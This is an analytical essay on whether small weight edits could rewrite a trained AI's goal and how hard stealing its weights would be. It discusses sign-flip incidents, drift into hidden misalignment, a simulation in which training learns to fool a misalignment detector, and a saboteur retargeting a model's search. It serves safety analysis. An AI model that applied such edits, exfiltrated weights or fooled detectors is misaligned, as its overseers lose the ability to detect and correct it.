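# Could small edits rewrite a trained AI's goal, and how hard would it be to steal its weights?

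## What weights, goals, edits and exfiltration are

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that, together with the network's design, determine what the model does. Some writers on AI safety argue that any model able to pursue goals competently is close to catastrophe, even if its present goal is good, because a small change to its weights could give it a bad one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a wiki article last updated in 2017, that the design of an AI that maximises exactly what people value is close to the design of one that minimises it. Doubters usually reply that nobody can simply edit a goal inside a neural network, that the weights are terabytes of guarded data, and that a thief would need scarce computers to run or retrain them. These replies depend on the model, the building where its weights are kept and the thief,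 so they may be true of some models and not others.

### Weights and their size

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of numbers (weight matrices) and applies some fixed functions to the results. The model ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. Most of its weights, also known as parameters, are the entries in these tables. A report on securing weights by the research organisation RAND defines them as all the learnable parameters that come out of training. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's law on frontier models, defines a weight almost the same way, as a number that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Neither definition includes the prompt, which is the text that a user or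 operator gives the model. Changing the prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing any weights.

The size of the file is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. One trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte each and 2 TB at two bytes each. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. Developers can store the same model at four, two or one bytes per parameter, losing some precision with each reduction, so the amount of data a thief would have to copy depends on both the parameter count and the storage format.

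Running a model, called inference, reads the weights without changing them. An inference server, the computer that answers users' requests, holds a copy of the weights. Training changes them: the computer compares the model's output with what the trainer wanted, works out which way to adjust each weight, makes the adjustments, and repeats. Training needs more hardware than inference because it has to keep those corrections and some running averages in memory beside the weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of cheaper training methods, reports that training all of GPT-3's weights takes 1.2 TB of memory, more than three times the size of the weights themselves at two bytes each.

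### Goals, without assuming that a model has one

A goal-directed system chooses its actions by how well they serve some outcome, and changes them when circumstances change. The second condition matters more, and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water very well, but it wouldn't adjust if somebody widened the pipe, so it isn't goal-directed.

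Their other example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way one time in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is then moved so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will go left once it learns of the change. This test is useful to an assessor because nobody needs to know the goal beforehand.

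Kenton and colleagues' definition is awkward for trained networks, though. They point out that a policy learned by reinforcement learning (training by reward for good outcomes) usually can't adapt once training has stopped, so their definition counts the training process as the agent and generally excludes the finished network. Language models are less clear-cut because they can receive news of changed circumstances through the prompt while their weights stay frozen.

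Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, observed this on a small scale. They gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B (whose weights anyone may download) a map of a grid and told it to walk to a marked square. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or mirrored the map, or swapped the start with the target. The model was adapting its moves to a goal, but that goal came from the prompt, and with a different prompt the same model would have headed for a different square. It was also drawn to keys that served no assigned purpose. In grids with a key but no door to open, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The prompt had explained what keys were for, so it is hard to say how much of this tendency came from the weights.

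"The model's goal" can mean the model's default aim, which comes from its weights, or a temporary aim that a user gives it. An edit to the weights could replace the default aim. It could also change how the model handles the aims users give it, for instance by making it drop them under some condition.

Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards a given goal, which separates a model that can't do a task from one that can but doesn't fully use its abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. For example, a mouse looking for cheese in a maze may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and its behaviour in that one maze fits all three. The same ambiguity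 makes it hard to name a model's goal exactly, but judging an edit only requires knowing whether the edited system's choices now serve a noticeably different outcome and continue to serve it when circumstances change.

### Ways to change a model, and ways to take it

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. In its plain form it may adjust every weight. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is the economical version, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced: freeze each large matrix $W$, train two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ beside it, and use

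$$W' = W + AB$$

in its place. For GPT-3 they cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000, which leaves about 17.5 million, or 35 megabytes (MB) at two bytes each. Another setting that *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* quotes used 37.7 million, about 75 MB. Either would fit on an old memory stick, next to a model of 350 GB.

A direct edit skips the training run. Somebody computes a change from what they know of the network and writes it into the weights.

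Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the developer's control, whether a person or the AI itself does it. Egress is the traffic that leaves a server or a building, and an egress limit caps how much may leave in a given time.

### Three senses of a small edit

An edit can be small because it changes few numbers, because it takes little information to write down, or because finding it takes little computing and little knowledge of the model. The closeness argument depends on edits being small in the third sense, or something close to it, but much of the evidence people cite in the dispute is about the other two.

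One matrix is enough to pull them apart. A matrix of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67,108,864 entries. Take one list $u$ of 8,192 numbers and another list $v$ of the same length, and add to the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ the product of the matching numbers:

$$W'_{ij} = W_{ij} + u_i v_j$$

This is a rank-one edit. The two lists together hold 16,384 numbers, one for every 4,096 entries in the matrix, but the edit changes every entry if neither list contains a zero. The table compares it with other changes to the same matrix, allowing two bytes for each value and, for scattered changes, 26 bits for each entry's position.

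| Change to the matrix | Entries that change | Data needed to write it down |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | 1 | about 5 bytes |
| A scattered 1% of entries | 671,089 | about 3.5 MB |
| Rank-one edit | up to 67,108,864 | about 33 kilobytes |
| Every entry, independently | 67,108,864 | about 134 MB |

So an edit that changes one entry in a hundred can take about a hundred times as much data to describe as one that changes every entry. Listing the positions more efficiently narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The table doesn't show how hard it is to find an edit, because the edit's shape doesn't determine that. Any 16,384 numbers make a rank-one edit, but almost none of those edits would have an effect anyone wanted.

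Experiments on real models show the same difference between damaging a model and steering it. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) examines single weights on which a whole model seems to depend. Setting a few of them to zero in OLMo-1B, a small open model, made its predictions of ordinary text thousands of times worse on the standard measure. Its score on a four-choice science test fell from 61% to 27%, where guessing gives 25%. In five other models, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect. When the researchers trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest, the test score again dropped to the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen positions in the same layers raised it to 64%. Changing a small number of weights can therefore improve a model a little, but the weights that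 do the most damage when removed were a poor choice for such an edit.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning and found between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights effectively unchanged. But the changes were spread over nearly every matrix, and in the four models whose update ranks they list, the average rank was above 99% of the maximum possible. An update's rank is the number of rank-one edits that must be added together to reproduce it, so these updates can't be described as compactly as a low-rank adapter can. A rank-one edit can change every weight in a matrix and still take far fewer numbers to describe.

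How many weights count as changed depends on the precision at which they are stored. In the common 16-bit format BF16, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's own size is lost to rounding. A weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before the stored number changes. Training software also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which smaller changes accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured both copies during reinforcement learning of a 30-billion-parameter model. Fewer than 1% of the 16-bit weights changed between one synchronisation and the next, but a much larger share of the 32-bit weights did, so the low figure is partly a result of the 16-bit format.

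*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the most extreme example of an edit that is short to write down. The researchers fixed a rule for turning a few numbers into changes throughout a model with 7.6 billion parameters, then trained only those few numbers. Training 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, raised the model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76% to 91%. That gain may be overstated, because a second table in the paper uses other researchers' figure of 88% for the model before this training, which reduces the gain to under four points. On an average of six maths tests, however, the same 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2.

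Finding those 26 bytes took much more work than storing them. A training run on the school problems went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each, for a total of 90,000 attempted answers. The researchers tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, and they needed an automatic way to check whether each answer was right. The edit also probably relied on skill the model already had, since Morris and colleagues suspect that this family of models was originally trained on similar problems. These results don't concern goals, but they do show that a tiny edit isn't necessarily easy to find.

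How hard it is to find an edit also depends on who is looking. A developer's own engineer has the weights, the training code and the machines, while an outsider may have none of them. Once someone publishes a harmful edit, anyone with the same weights can apply it with almost no effort, though the same numbers would generally be useless in a differently trained model. In Yudkowsky's example, a cosmic ray flips the sign of an AI's values. This edit is small in every sense, because it changes one bit, takes one bit to describe, and is easy to find for anyone who knows where the bit is. It requires a design in which a single sign governs the whole goal, and experiments would be needed to tell whether trained networks have anything like that.

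### Two routes

Someone could make a harmful edit to the weights where the developer keeps them, so that the developer's own servers run the altered model, or copy the weights out first and edit them elsewhere. California's law covers both. In AGORA's text, it requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law's reporting duty is narrower. Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft or edit that causes neither need not be reported under that rule. This follows amendments that California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described as limiting some categories to cases of actual harm.

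The usual replies apply very differently to the two routes. An attacker who edits the weights in place doesn't have to copy terabytes out or supply any computers. An egress limit doesn't prevent the edit, because the adapter or the pair of lists is small and is sent in rather than out. The attacker does need permission to write to the weights, and the change has to survive whatever checks the developer runs before and during use. An attacker who steals the weights and then edits them needs the whole copy and the hardware, but nobody checks the model after the theft.

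To judge either route for a particular model, an assessor has to settle these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does competence at pursuing goals really put a system close to catastrophe, and close in which sense?
2. Is the model's goal, if it has one, stored in one place?
3. How much can a direct edit change?
4. How much retraining does it take to change what the model pursues?
5. How long would it take to copy the weights out?
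6. How well does the developer guard them, and how could an outsider check?
7. What would a thief still need after the theft, and how much could the thief have had without one?

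## The argument that a capable goal-directed system is close to catastrophe

Yudkowsky thinks that an AI powerful enough to save the world can't avoid being close to one that would destroy it. A "simple negative miracle", meaning one unlucky change such as a reversed sign, would take it from the first to the second. People who apply this argument to a real model usually want the further conclusion that the model is dangerous to have around, and for that they need five premises:

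1. An AI that can do something decisive, such as preventing a disaster that people can't prevent, must be good at finding plans that work in spite of obstacles.
2. Skill at finding such plans serves a bad goal about as well as a good one.
3. So a short change, which replaces the goal and leaves the skill alone, would make the system catastrophic.
4. Accident, drift or somebody's intention is reasonably likely to bring that change about.
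5. Nobody would catch the changed system in time.

Yudkowsky's page is mostly about the first three, which establish that catastrophe is close but not that it is likely.

Support for the first premise is thin because it rests on the plans people have thought of, and they may have missed others. In 2021 the researcher Nate Soares wrote that Yudkowsky seemed confident that "anything capable of saving our skins is likely scary-adjacent". Soares explained on Yudkowsky's behalf that every plan people could concretely picture for saving the world was either scary-adjacent or unable to do the job. He expected Richard Ngo, an AI researcher arguing the other side, to reply that people were assuming the decisive moment would come in a world much like the present one, and it may not.

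An assessor doesn't need this premise to judge a particular model, though. The assessor only needs to know whether the model could find and carry out a catastrophic plan if it had a reason to, and tests of its abilities provide direct evidence of that. If it couldn't, a bad goal would make it unpleasant but not catastrophic, and the remaining premises wouldn't matter much.

### What a new goal costs to describe

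The second and third premises have a mathematical core. Suppose a system really does consist of two parts: a planner $P$, which proposes plans and predicts their results, and a goal $U$, which gives each result a score. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ (its Kolmogorov complexity), and let $K(x \mid y)$ be the same length for a program that gets $y$ for free. Then for any other goal $U'$,

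$$K\big((P,U') \mid (P,U)\big) \le K(U') + c$$

where $c$ is the small fixed cost of the instruction "keep the planner and use this goal instead". However complicated the planner is, it doesn't add to the bill. If the new goal is the exact opposite of the old one, even $K(U')$ drops out, because "put a minus sign in front of the goal" is a complete description. This is the sense in which an AI that maximises $V$, Yudkowsky's symbol for what people truly value, is a neighbour of one that maximises $-V$.

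The distance from a good goal to some simple bad one is probably shorter than the distance back. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a blog post that paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. The Wentworth character claims that goal-seeking takes few bits to specify and human values take a great many, which would explain the difference. But a planner that can cope with people must have learned a lot about them, including what they want. Its description may then already contain most of $V$, and a short pointer to the right part would be enough. So I would not rely on this asymmetry for a system that knows people well.

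The bound is correct, but it measures only the length of a description. "The network that results from training this one for a year on the opposite reward" is also a short description, and the bound does not include the year of training needed to produce that network. The bound also assumes that the system has a separate component for its goal. Programmers can write a system that way, but training may not produce one.

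Even where a program has explicit scores, reversing them may not make it pursue the opposite goal competently. Suppose an agent can either walk away, which is worth 0, or pick up a key that opens both a good door worth 10 and a bad door worth −10. If its goal is reversed, a planner that looks ahead picks up the key and opens the bad door, doing all the damage it can. Some game-playing programs instead learn, for each move, the total score they can expect if they play well from then on. The totals would be 10 for picking up the key and 0 for walking away. If their signs are reversed, the agent compares −10 with 0, walks away, and does no damage, because the learned totals still assume that its later moves will serve the old goal. So the second premise holds for the look-ahead planner but not for the program with learned totals, even though both have numbers whose sign somebody could reverse.

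### Two scores with the sign reversed

Reversed signs do happen in practice. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2, a language model, to continue passages in ways that human raters liked. They used the version with 774 million parameters, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The raters' choices trained a second network, the reward model, which gave each continuation a number $r$. Training then pushed GPT-2 towards a high value of

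$$r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The second term penalizes the new model for departing from the text the original model would have written. KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model tends to find badly written text that still gets a high score.

While the team was reorganising its code, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the penalty. This description fits two reversals in the expression $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. Reversing the whole expression gives $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the model for writing what the original model would almost never write, and nearly all such text is gibberish. Reversing the penalty again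 gives $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards fluent English that the raters would hate.

A standard formula describes how bad this gets. If the original model writes a continuation $y$ with probability $\rho(y)$, the ideal result of the intended training is a probability proportional to $\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and the ideal result of the reversed training is proportional to $\rho(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}$. The table applies this to an invented case with three kinds of continuation and $\beta = 0.1$.

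| Continuation | Rating | Original model | Intended training | Reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | +1 | 20% | 99.98% | under 0.001% |
| Neutral | 0 | 79% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Obscene | −1 | 1% | under 0.001% | 99.6% |

Something the original model did once in a hundred attempts becomes almost all the model does. The real run went much the same way. The raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during training, so they noticed only when it had finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line, so that any rater could halt a run that had gone wrong.

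The second case was deliberate. An arms-control conference had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for drugs, to speak about how such software might be misused. The software proposes molecules and scores them, normally penalising predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues changed the scoring to reward it. King’s College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts that within hours the software had produced 40,000 candidates that it predicted to be highly toxic. Urbina told Scientific American that the work "wasn’t any different from something we had done before".

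The researchers made none of the molecules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, pointed out to Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice. I think *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, is right that the case demonstrated how easily somebody could redirect the search but did not establish how toxic any particular candidate would have been.

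Both cases support the third premise for systems that consult an explicit score. They also show that a single flipped sign is too simple a picture, because each harmful version reversed only the part of the objective that made the output good for people and kept the part that made it competent. Reversing GPT-2's whole objective would have produced nonsense. The change that makes a good system dangerous is therefore a selective reversal, which is less likely to happen by accident than to be made by someone who knows what each term does.

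Neither case involved reversing anything inside a trained network. The OpenAI bug was in the code that passed the reward to the training process, and it took a training run to change the weights. The paper reports that such runs used about two million practice episodes, while the reward model used at most 60,000 human-labelled samples. The same bug would have had no effect if it had entered the code after training, because a finished GPT-2 doesn't use the reward model when it generates text. In the drug software, the reversed term was likewise part of a score that the company's scientists could read and change. These cases are therefore good evidence about what people can do if they can alter the reward code before or during training, but poor evidence about what people can do with only the finished weights.

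### Outcomes worse than extinction

Yudkowsky's page is mainly about hyperexistential risk, his term for the narrower danger that an AI brings about something worse than quickly killing everyone. Very few goals lead to this. Most simple goals would have an AI use people's atoms for something else, which would kill them but do nothing worse. To produce the worst outcomes, an AI has to single them out, and an AI with a full description of $V$ can do so because the description covers the worst outcomes as well as the best. Reversing the sign of $V$ would then make the AI pursue the worst ones. A blackmailer might have the same effect, since an AI that cares about $V$ and gives in to threats reveals which threat would work best.

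Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy $W$ to the AI's goal $V$, so that the AI pursues $V + W$. $W$ makes some harmless event, such as a particular string of characters on a piece of paper, the worst possible outcome. If the goal's sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than ordinary extinction, and blackmailers would threaten it with paper too. But a capable AI would see that people have a reason to produce the paper only because its own goal ranks that outcome worst, so it would drop $W$ when it designed its successor. The decoy could instead be an event that is bound to happen occasionally anyway, with so little weight that the AI spends only a small effort on preventing it, but Yudkowsky prefers a different approach.

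That approach is to leave the information out. A limited AI that carries out tasks and avoids side effects its operators haven't approved doesn't need a complete account of human values. If people label examples for it, they can give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". Reversing such an AI's goal might still kill everyone, but the reversed goal wouldn't single out anything worse than death.

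The GPT-2 bug is a harmless example of this principle. The raters' instructions reserved the lowest ratings for one kind of text, and the reversed training made the model produce that kind. If the raters had given all kinds of bad text the same low rating, then by the formula above, the reversed model would have written them in about the same proportions relative to one another as the original model did. It would still have been a bad model, but it would not have written only what its makers most wanted to avoid.

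Readers of the page raised two difficulties. An AI that can't tell extinction from something worse won't care which it gets if it has to choose. It is also hard to see how anything could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, since so much of valuing is preferring one thing to another. The second difficulty is especially serious for language models, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which describes what people dread in as much detail as what they hope for. A developer can still leave such distinctions out of the reward, but the model will already have learned them.

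### How likely a nearby catastrophe is

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend keeping AI designs far from ordinary catastrophes, because he thinks that can't be done. He compares AI to a calculator adding 17 and 17. A calculator that outputs 34 is very close in design to one that outputs −34, but this doesn't worry anyone, and engineers just try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. He thinks this is plausibly the best anyone can do for AI too. On his account, being close to catastrophe is a reason to control errors carefully, but it doesn't by itself make those errors probable.

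Suppose one bit in a model held the sign of its goal. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each has 16 trillion bits, so a cosmic ray that flipped one at random would have a 1 in 16 trillion chance of hitting that bit. Someone who knew the bit's address would hit it on the first attempt. The change is equally short to describe in both cases, but its probability is very different. The fourth premise therefore combines a claim about accidents, which depends on how many of the possible changes are catastrophic, with a claim about deliberate changes, which depends on who can find such a change and has permission to make it.

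In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the GPT-2 incident, one commenter gave less than a one-in-a-million chance that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everybody before its makers noticed. This commenter had made the mistake of reversing an objective many times, and thought the most likely result was a system that failed to learn anything. Another commenter, who had started at around 1 in 3,000, lowered that estimate tenfold on hearing this, but also noted that the accident had already happened at a major company, on an important system. These figures are guesses, and are less informative than the commenters' reasons for disagreeing.

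The argument depends on whether a system becomes competent before or after it is given its goal. If it starts out knowing nothing and learns under a reversed goal, it will behave visibly badly long before it is clever enough to hide this, so people can switch it off. If it already knows a great deal about the world when a goal is "slotted in", it may never go through that stage. The first commenter agreed that a reversed goal could be serious in the second case, but doubted that anybody would build AI that way.

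I think the usual way of training language models falls somewhere between these two, and closer to the second than the commenter allowed. Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives it much of its knowledge, and then use rewards to shape what it does with that knowledge. GPT-2 could already write fluent English before it was trained with rewards, so the reversed run produced fluent but obscene text. GPT-2 had no separate slot for a goal, and the change took a training run. But the model skipped the clumsy stage that should have revealed the bug, and the people in charge found out only when the run was over. GPT-2 was far too weak for this to matter, so the incident bears on the fifth premise only as a warning about unattended runs.

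### Drift and random damage

Accidents can happen gradually. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider whether an AI that starts out aligned, meaning it has the aims its developers intended, would generally lose those aims over a long series of modifications. They include the harder case in which developers keep testing for bad aims and correcting what they find, but always use the same imperfect tests.

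The argument for drift rests on an analogy with thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is a special arrangement of heat, and the random motion of molecules undoes it. Alignment is also a special arrangement, so random changes to the weights or to a long-term memory should undo it too. But the same reasoning also counts against drift. To pass the developers' tests, a drifting model's misalignment must stay hidden, and the model must keep doing its work well. Hidden misalignment is just as special as alignment, so it isn't obvious why a model should drift from alignment to hidden misalignment and not back.

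Something has to break the symmetry, and the candidate is the counting argument that many more goals are compatible with pretending to be aligned than with being aligned. In terms of weights, this amounts to three claims. First, the settings that produce hidden misalignment take up far more room in total than the settings that produce alignment. Second, paths lead from one to the other along which the model's performance never gets much worse, since training would otherwise push it back. Third, a long enough run of training tends to end up in the larger region, wherever it started. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

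Their evidence was mixed but leaned against drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, had no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its written reasoning looked mostly benign. The bad behaviour they had seen in other models mostly resembled characters from the training text, or habits that rewards had directly encouraged. In a small experiment, they also trained two models on ordinary instruction-following examples, which neither rewarded nor punished good aims, and then gave the models chances to break the law to protect themselves. Llama-3-70B-Instruct hardly changed. In GPT-4o-mini, the share of bad choices rose and then fell, which drift doesn't predict and which they couldn't explain.

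Their simulations suggest why drift might be slow even if it is real. In one, 10,000 aligned agents each have their own probability of going bad at every step, and some are detectable when they do. The simulation removes the bad agents it can detect and replaces them with aligned ones whose traits are copied from the current population. Agents that go bad quickly soon disappear. After 10 steps, most of the survivors are of a kind that takes more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps, more than 20. The aligned share therefore falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, dropping about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. If the starting population has fewer slow drifters, many more agents go bad undetected before the decline levels off.

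A second, less comforting simulation has a single model with four adjustable numbers, and the training signal includes the output of a misalignment detector. Each correction makes the model slightly better aligned and the detector slightly less reliable, until the detector indicates perfect alignment regardless of how aligned the model is. When the researchers added a small penalty for fooling the detector, on the assumption that fooling it would damage the model's other abilities, alignment no longer fell to zero. It is unknown whether fooling a detector does such damage in real models. The researchers guess that the drift hypothesis is false or that drift is too slow to cause trouble, though they allow that more powerful systems may behave differently.

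One reader commented that when further changes break a model's fine-tuning, the model naturally goes back to behaving like the original text predictor, which may be bad in an incoherent way but doesn't amount to a new goal. The same reader made an exception for designs with a separate planner and goal, where the part that assigns value could break while the model of the world stayed intact. Random damage to weights is usually too crude to break only that part. When Subramanian and colleagues set a few crucial weights in OLMo-1B to zero, the model ended up guessing on a science test, and a model that can only guess can't pursue any goal effectively.

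None of this is reassuring about deliberate edits. Random drift would have to produce a change that alters the goal but spares the abilities, and most changes affect neither or ruin both. A person can try many changes, measure the model's abilities after each one, and discard the failures. For sabotage, then, the size of the catastrophic region, which is the subject of the drift debate, matters much less than the resources each attempt requires.

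### Planners that only answer questions

Developers could try to get farther from catastrophe by building a planner that never acts. People would ask it for a plan, read it, and decide whether to carry it out. Such a system might seem to have no goal that anyone could corrupt.

The Wentworth character in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* disagrees, and places the danger in the plans themselves. If every possible plan for curing cancer were listed and ranked by how likely it is to work, most wouldn't work. Most of those that would, he claims, involve acquiring resources and power, and most ways of acquiring power are bad for people. This would be true even if nobody had built an agent. Anyone who wants to read the plans and reject the bad ones has to be able to recognise them, and may have to read a very large number before reaching a good one.

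Ngo replied in the comments that the argument has exactly the same form if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs beat grandmasters every day without seizing power. He listed tasks of increasing difficulty, from chess through proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company to taking over the galaxy. He guessed that the argument failed for the Riemann hypothesis as well as for chess, but accepted that it held for taking over the galaxy. He wanted a reason for drawing the line at one task rather than another. People do need a great deal of drive to cure diseases, but they are also bad at much abstract thinking, which is why machines without any drive beat them at chess.

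Some of the answers Ngo got described what a very powerful optimiser would do if told to win at chess, such as interfering with its opponent. He didn't dispute that, but he was asking how much agency the first system able to do a given task would need. A system can do a task very well without doing it in the most ruthless way possible. Another commenter gave what looks to me like a better account of chess. The program searches only among chess moves, and its designers can specify exactly what counts as winning. Neither is true of founding a company. On this account, the line depends on how much of the world the search covers and how completely people can state what they want.

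A long comment under the post gives a more mechanical reason to doubt that a system that only answers questions stays distinct from one that acts. Plans for a messy world depend on what happens along the way. A research programme of 40 experiments with two possible results each has $2^{40}$ sequences of results, about 1.1 trillion, and a complete written plan would need an entry for each. The question-answerer therefore has four options. It can report that it found no plan, or run out of time and memory. It can propose a plan that includes building another system to think as events unfold, in which case that other system is the one to worry about. Or it can repeatedly ask for the latest results and suggest only the next step, in which case people are carrying out the moves of something that behaves very like an agent. The commenter allowed that a cure for cancer might not need this kind of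 planning, because a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

Other readers wondered whether the tree has to be written out. A good chess book teaches a few principles that cover an enormous number of positions instead of listing every game, and a far better book might teach better principles. But most of the readers who played chess doubted that any book could let a beginner beat a strong player, since someone still has to calculate at the board.

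A language model that answers questions is easy to turn into an agent. A short program that sends the model's answers to other software and returns the results is enough, and it doesn't change the weights. People who read each answer before the software acts on it are a safeguard if they can judge what they read. But they aren't part of the model, so somebody who copied the weights could run it without them.

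## How to tell whether a model's goal is stored in one place

The bound on description length assumed that the planner and the goal are in separate parts of the system. How hard it would be to find a harmful edit depends largely on whether a trained network has a similar structure. If one component holds the goal, someone who locates it can replace it without changing the model's skills, but if the goal consists of thousands of habits spread through the weights, more training may be the only way to change it.

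A satellite navigation program has an explicit goal. The driver enters a destination, and the program searches for a good route to it. Anyone who can change the destination can redirect the car without understanding how the search works.

A learned planner also works out future moves, but its planning, and whatever internal representation specifies its goal, came from training rather than from a programmer. To redirect the planner, an editor has to find that representation and work out how it encodes the goal.

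A model may act from a bundle of habits, with no goal stored anywhere. For example, an agent in a survival game may have learned to mine coal when it sees coal and holds a pickaxe, and to run when it sees a zombie. It can look purposeful, but turning it into a dedicated cow hunter means strengthening some habits and weakening others. Real networks may combine habits with stored goals.

Most experiments on the question change a network's activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input), not its weights. Unlike a change to the weights, a change to the activations lasts only as long as someone keeps making it.

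### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a way to make an AI safe by replacing its goal directly. The proposal makes two assumptions. The AI must have an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. It must also have developed a general-purpose search process, which can take many different goals as input and look for ways to reach them. Somebody with very good tools for reading networks would then:

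1. find the concept;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search so that the concept is its target.

Wentworth called this "retargeting the search." A saboteur could follow the same steps with a harmful target, so retargeting is close to the edit that the closeness argument's third premise requires.

The saboteur would have an easier job in one respect, because any of a large number of bad targets would do. Wentworth worried that a superintelligence aimed at a slightly wrong target would be a disaster, and expected that "human values" might be harder to express in the AI's internal language than "user intention". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that an AI's concepts of what people care about could be very fuzzy. This is a serious problem mainly for someone who needs exactly the right target.

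The assumption about search matters to both of them. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that nobody has a good picture of which algorithms networks learn, and that it is unclear what should count as search. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader argued that a model can't consider $10^{100}$ plans if it can perform only $10^{15}$ operations. It might compare ten plans or a million, but then most of the skill lies in coming up with those plans. If that skill is specific to the old goal, a new target won't help much.

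A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a search program starts on square 5 of a corridor numbered 0 to 10, and always explores next the square with the lowest value of

$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the distance already travelled and $h$ is a rough estimate (a heuristic) of the distance left. The old goal was square 10, so $h$ is the distance to 10. Somebody changes the goal to square 0 but forgets about $h$. Square 6 now has $f = 1 + 4 = 5$, and square 4 has $f = 1 + 6 = 7$. The program explores all five squares on the wrong side before it tries the first one on the right side. It does reach square 0 in the end, but in a problem with billions of branches it would probably run out of time.

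Wentworth replied that a program can generate its own heuristics. For example, a program solving a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a rough estimate of the path length, whatever the start and goal. Such heuristics depend on the environment, not the target, so they would still work after the goal was edited.

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a very strong chess program that combines search with a lot of knowledge about which positions lead to a win. Little of that knowledge would help if its new goal were to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. (A player starts with the maximum number of pawns, so that goal is already met, but the same point applies to keeping as many pawns as possible.) The commenter expected specialised methods to beat general ones by a wide margin. Others replied that people worry about AIs that can handle many kinds of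 task, and that a retargeted AI could be inefficient and still good enough.

Wentworth conceded that either assumption could fail, but suggested that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. If so, anyone who hopes for a model that is both highly capable and hard to redirect may be disappointed. His suggestion holds only if dangerous abilities require such a search. Stockfish shows that a program can be superhuman in one field while much of its skill is tied to one goal, but it is unclear how far this remains true of systems that work in many fields.

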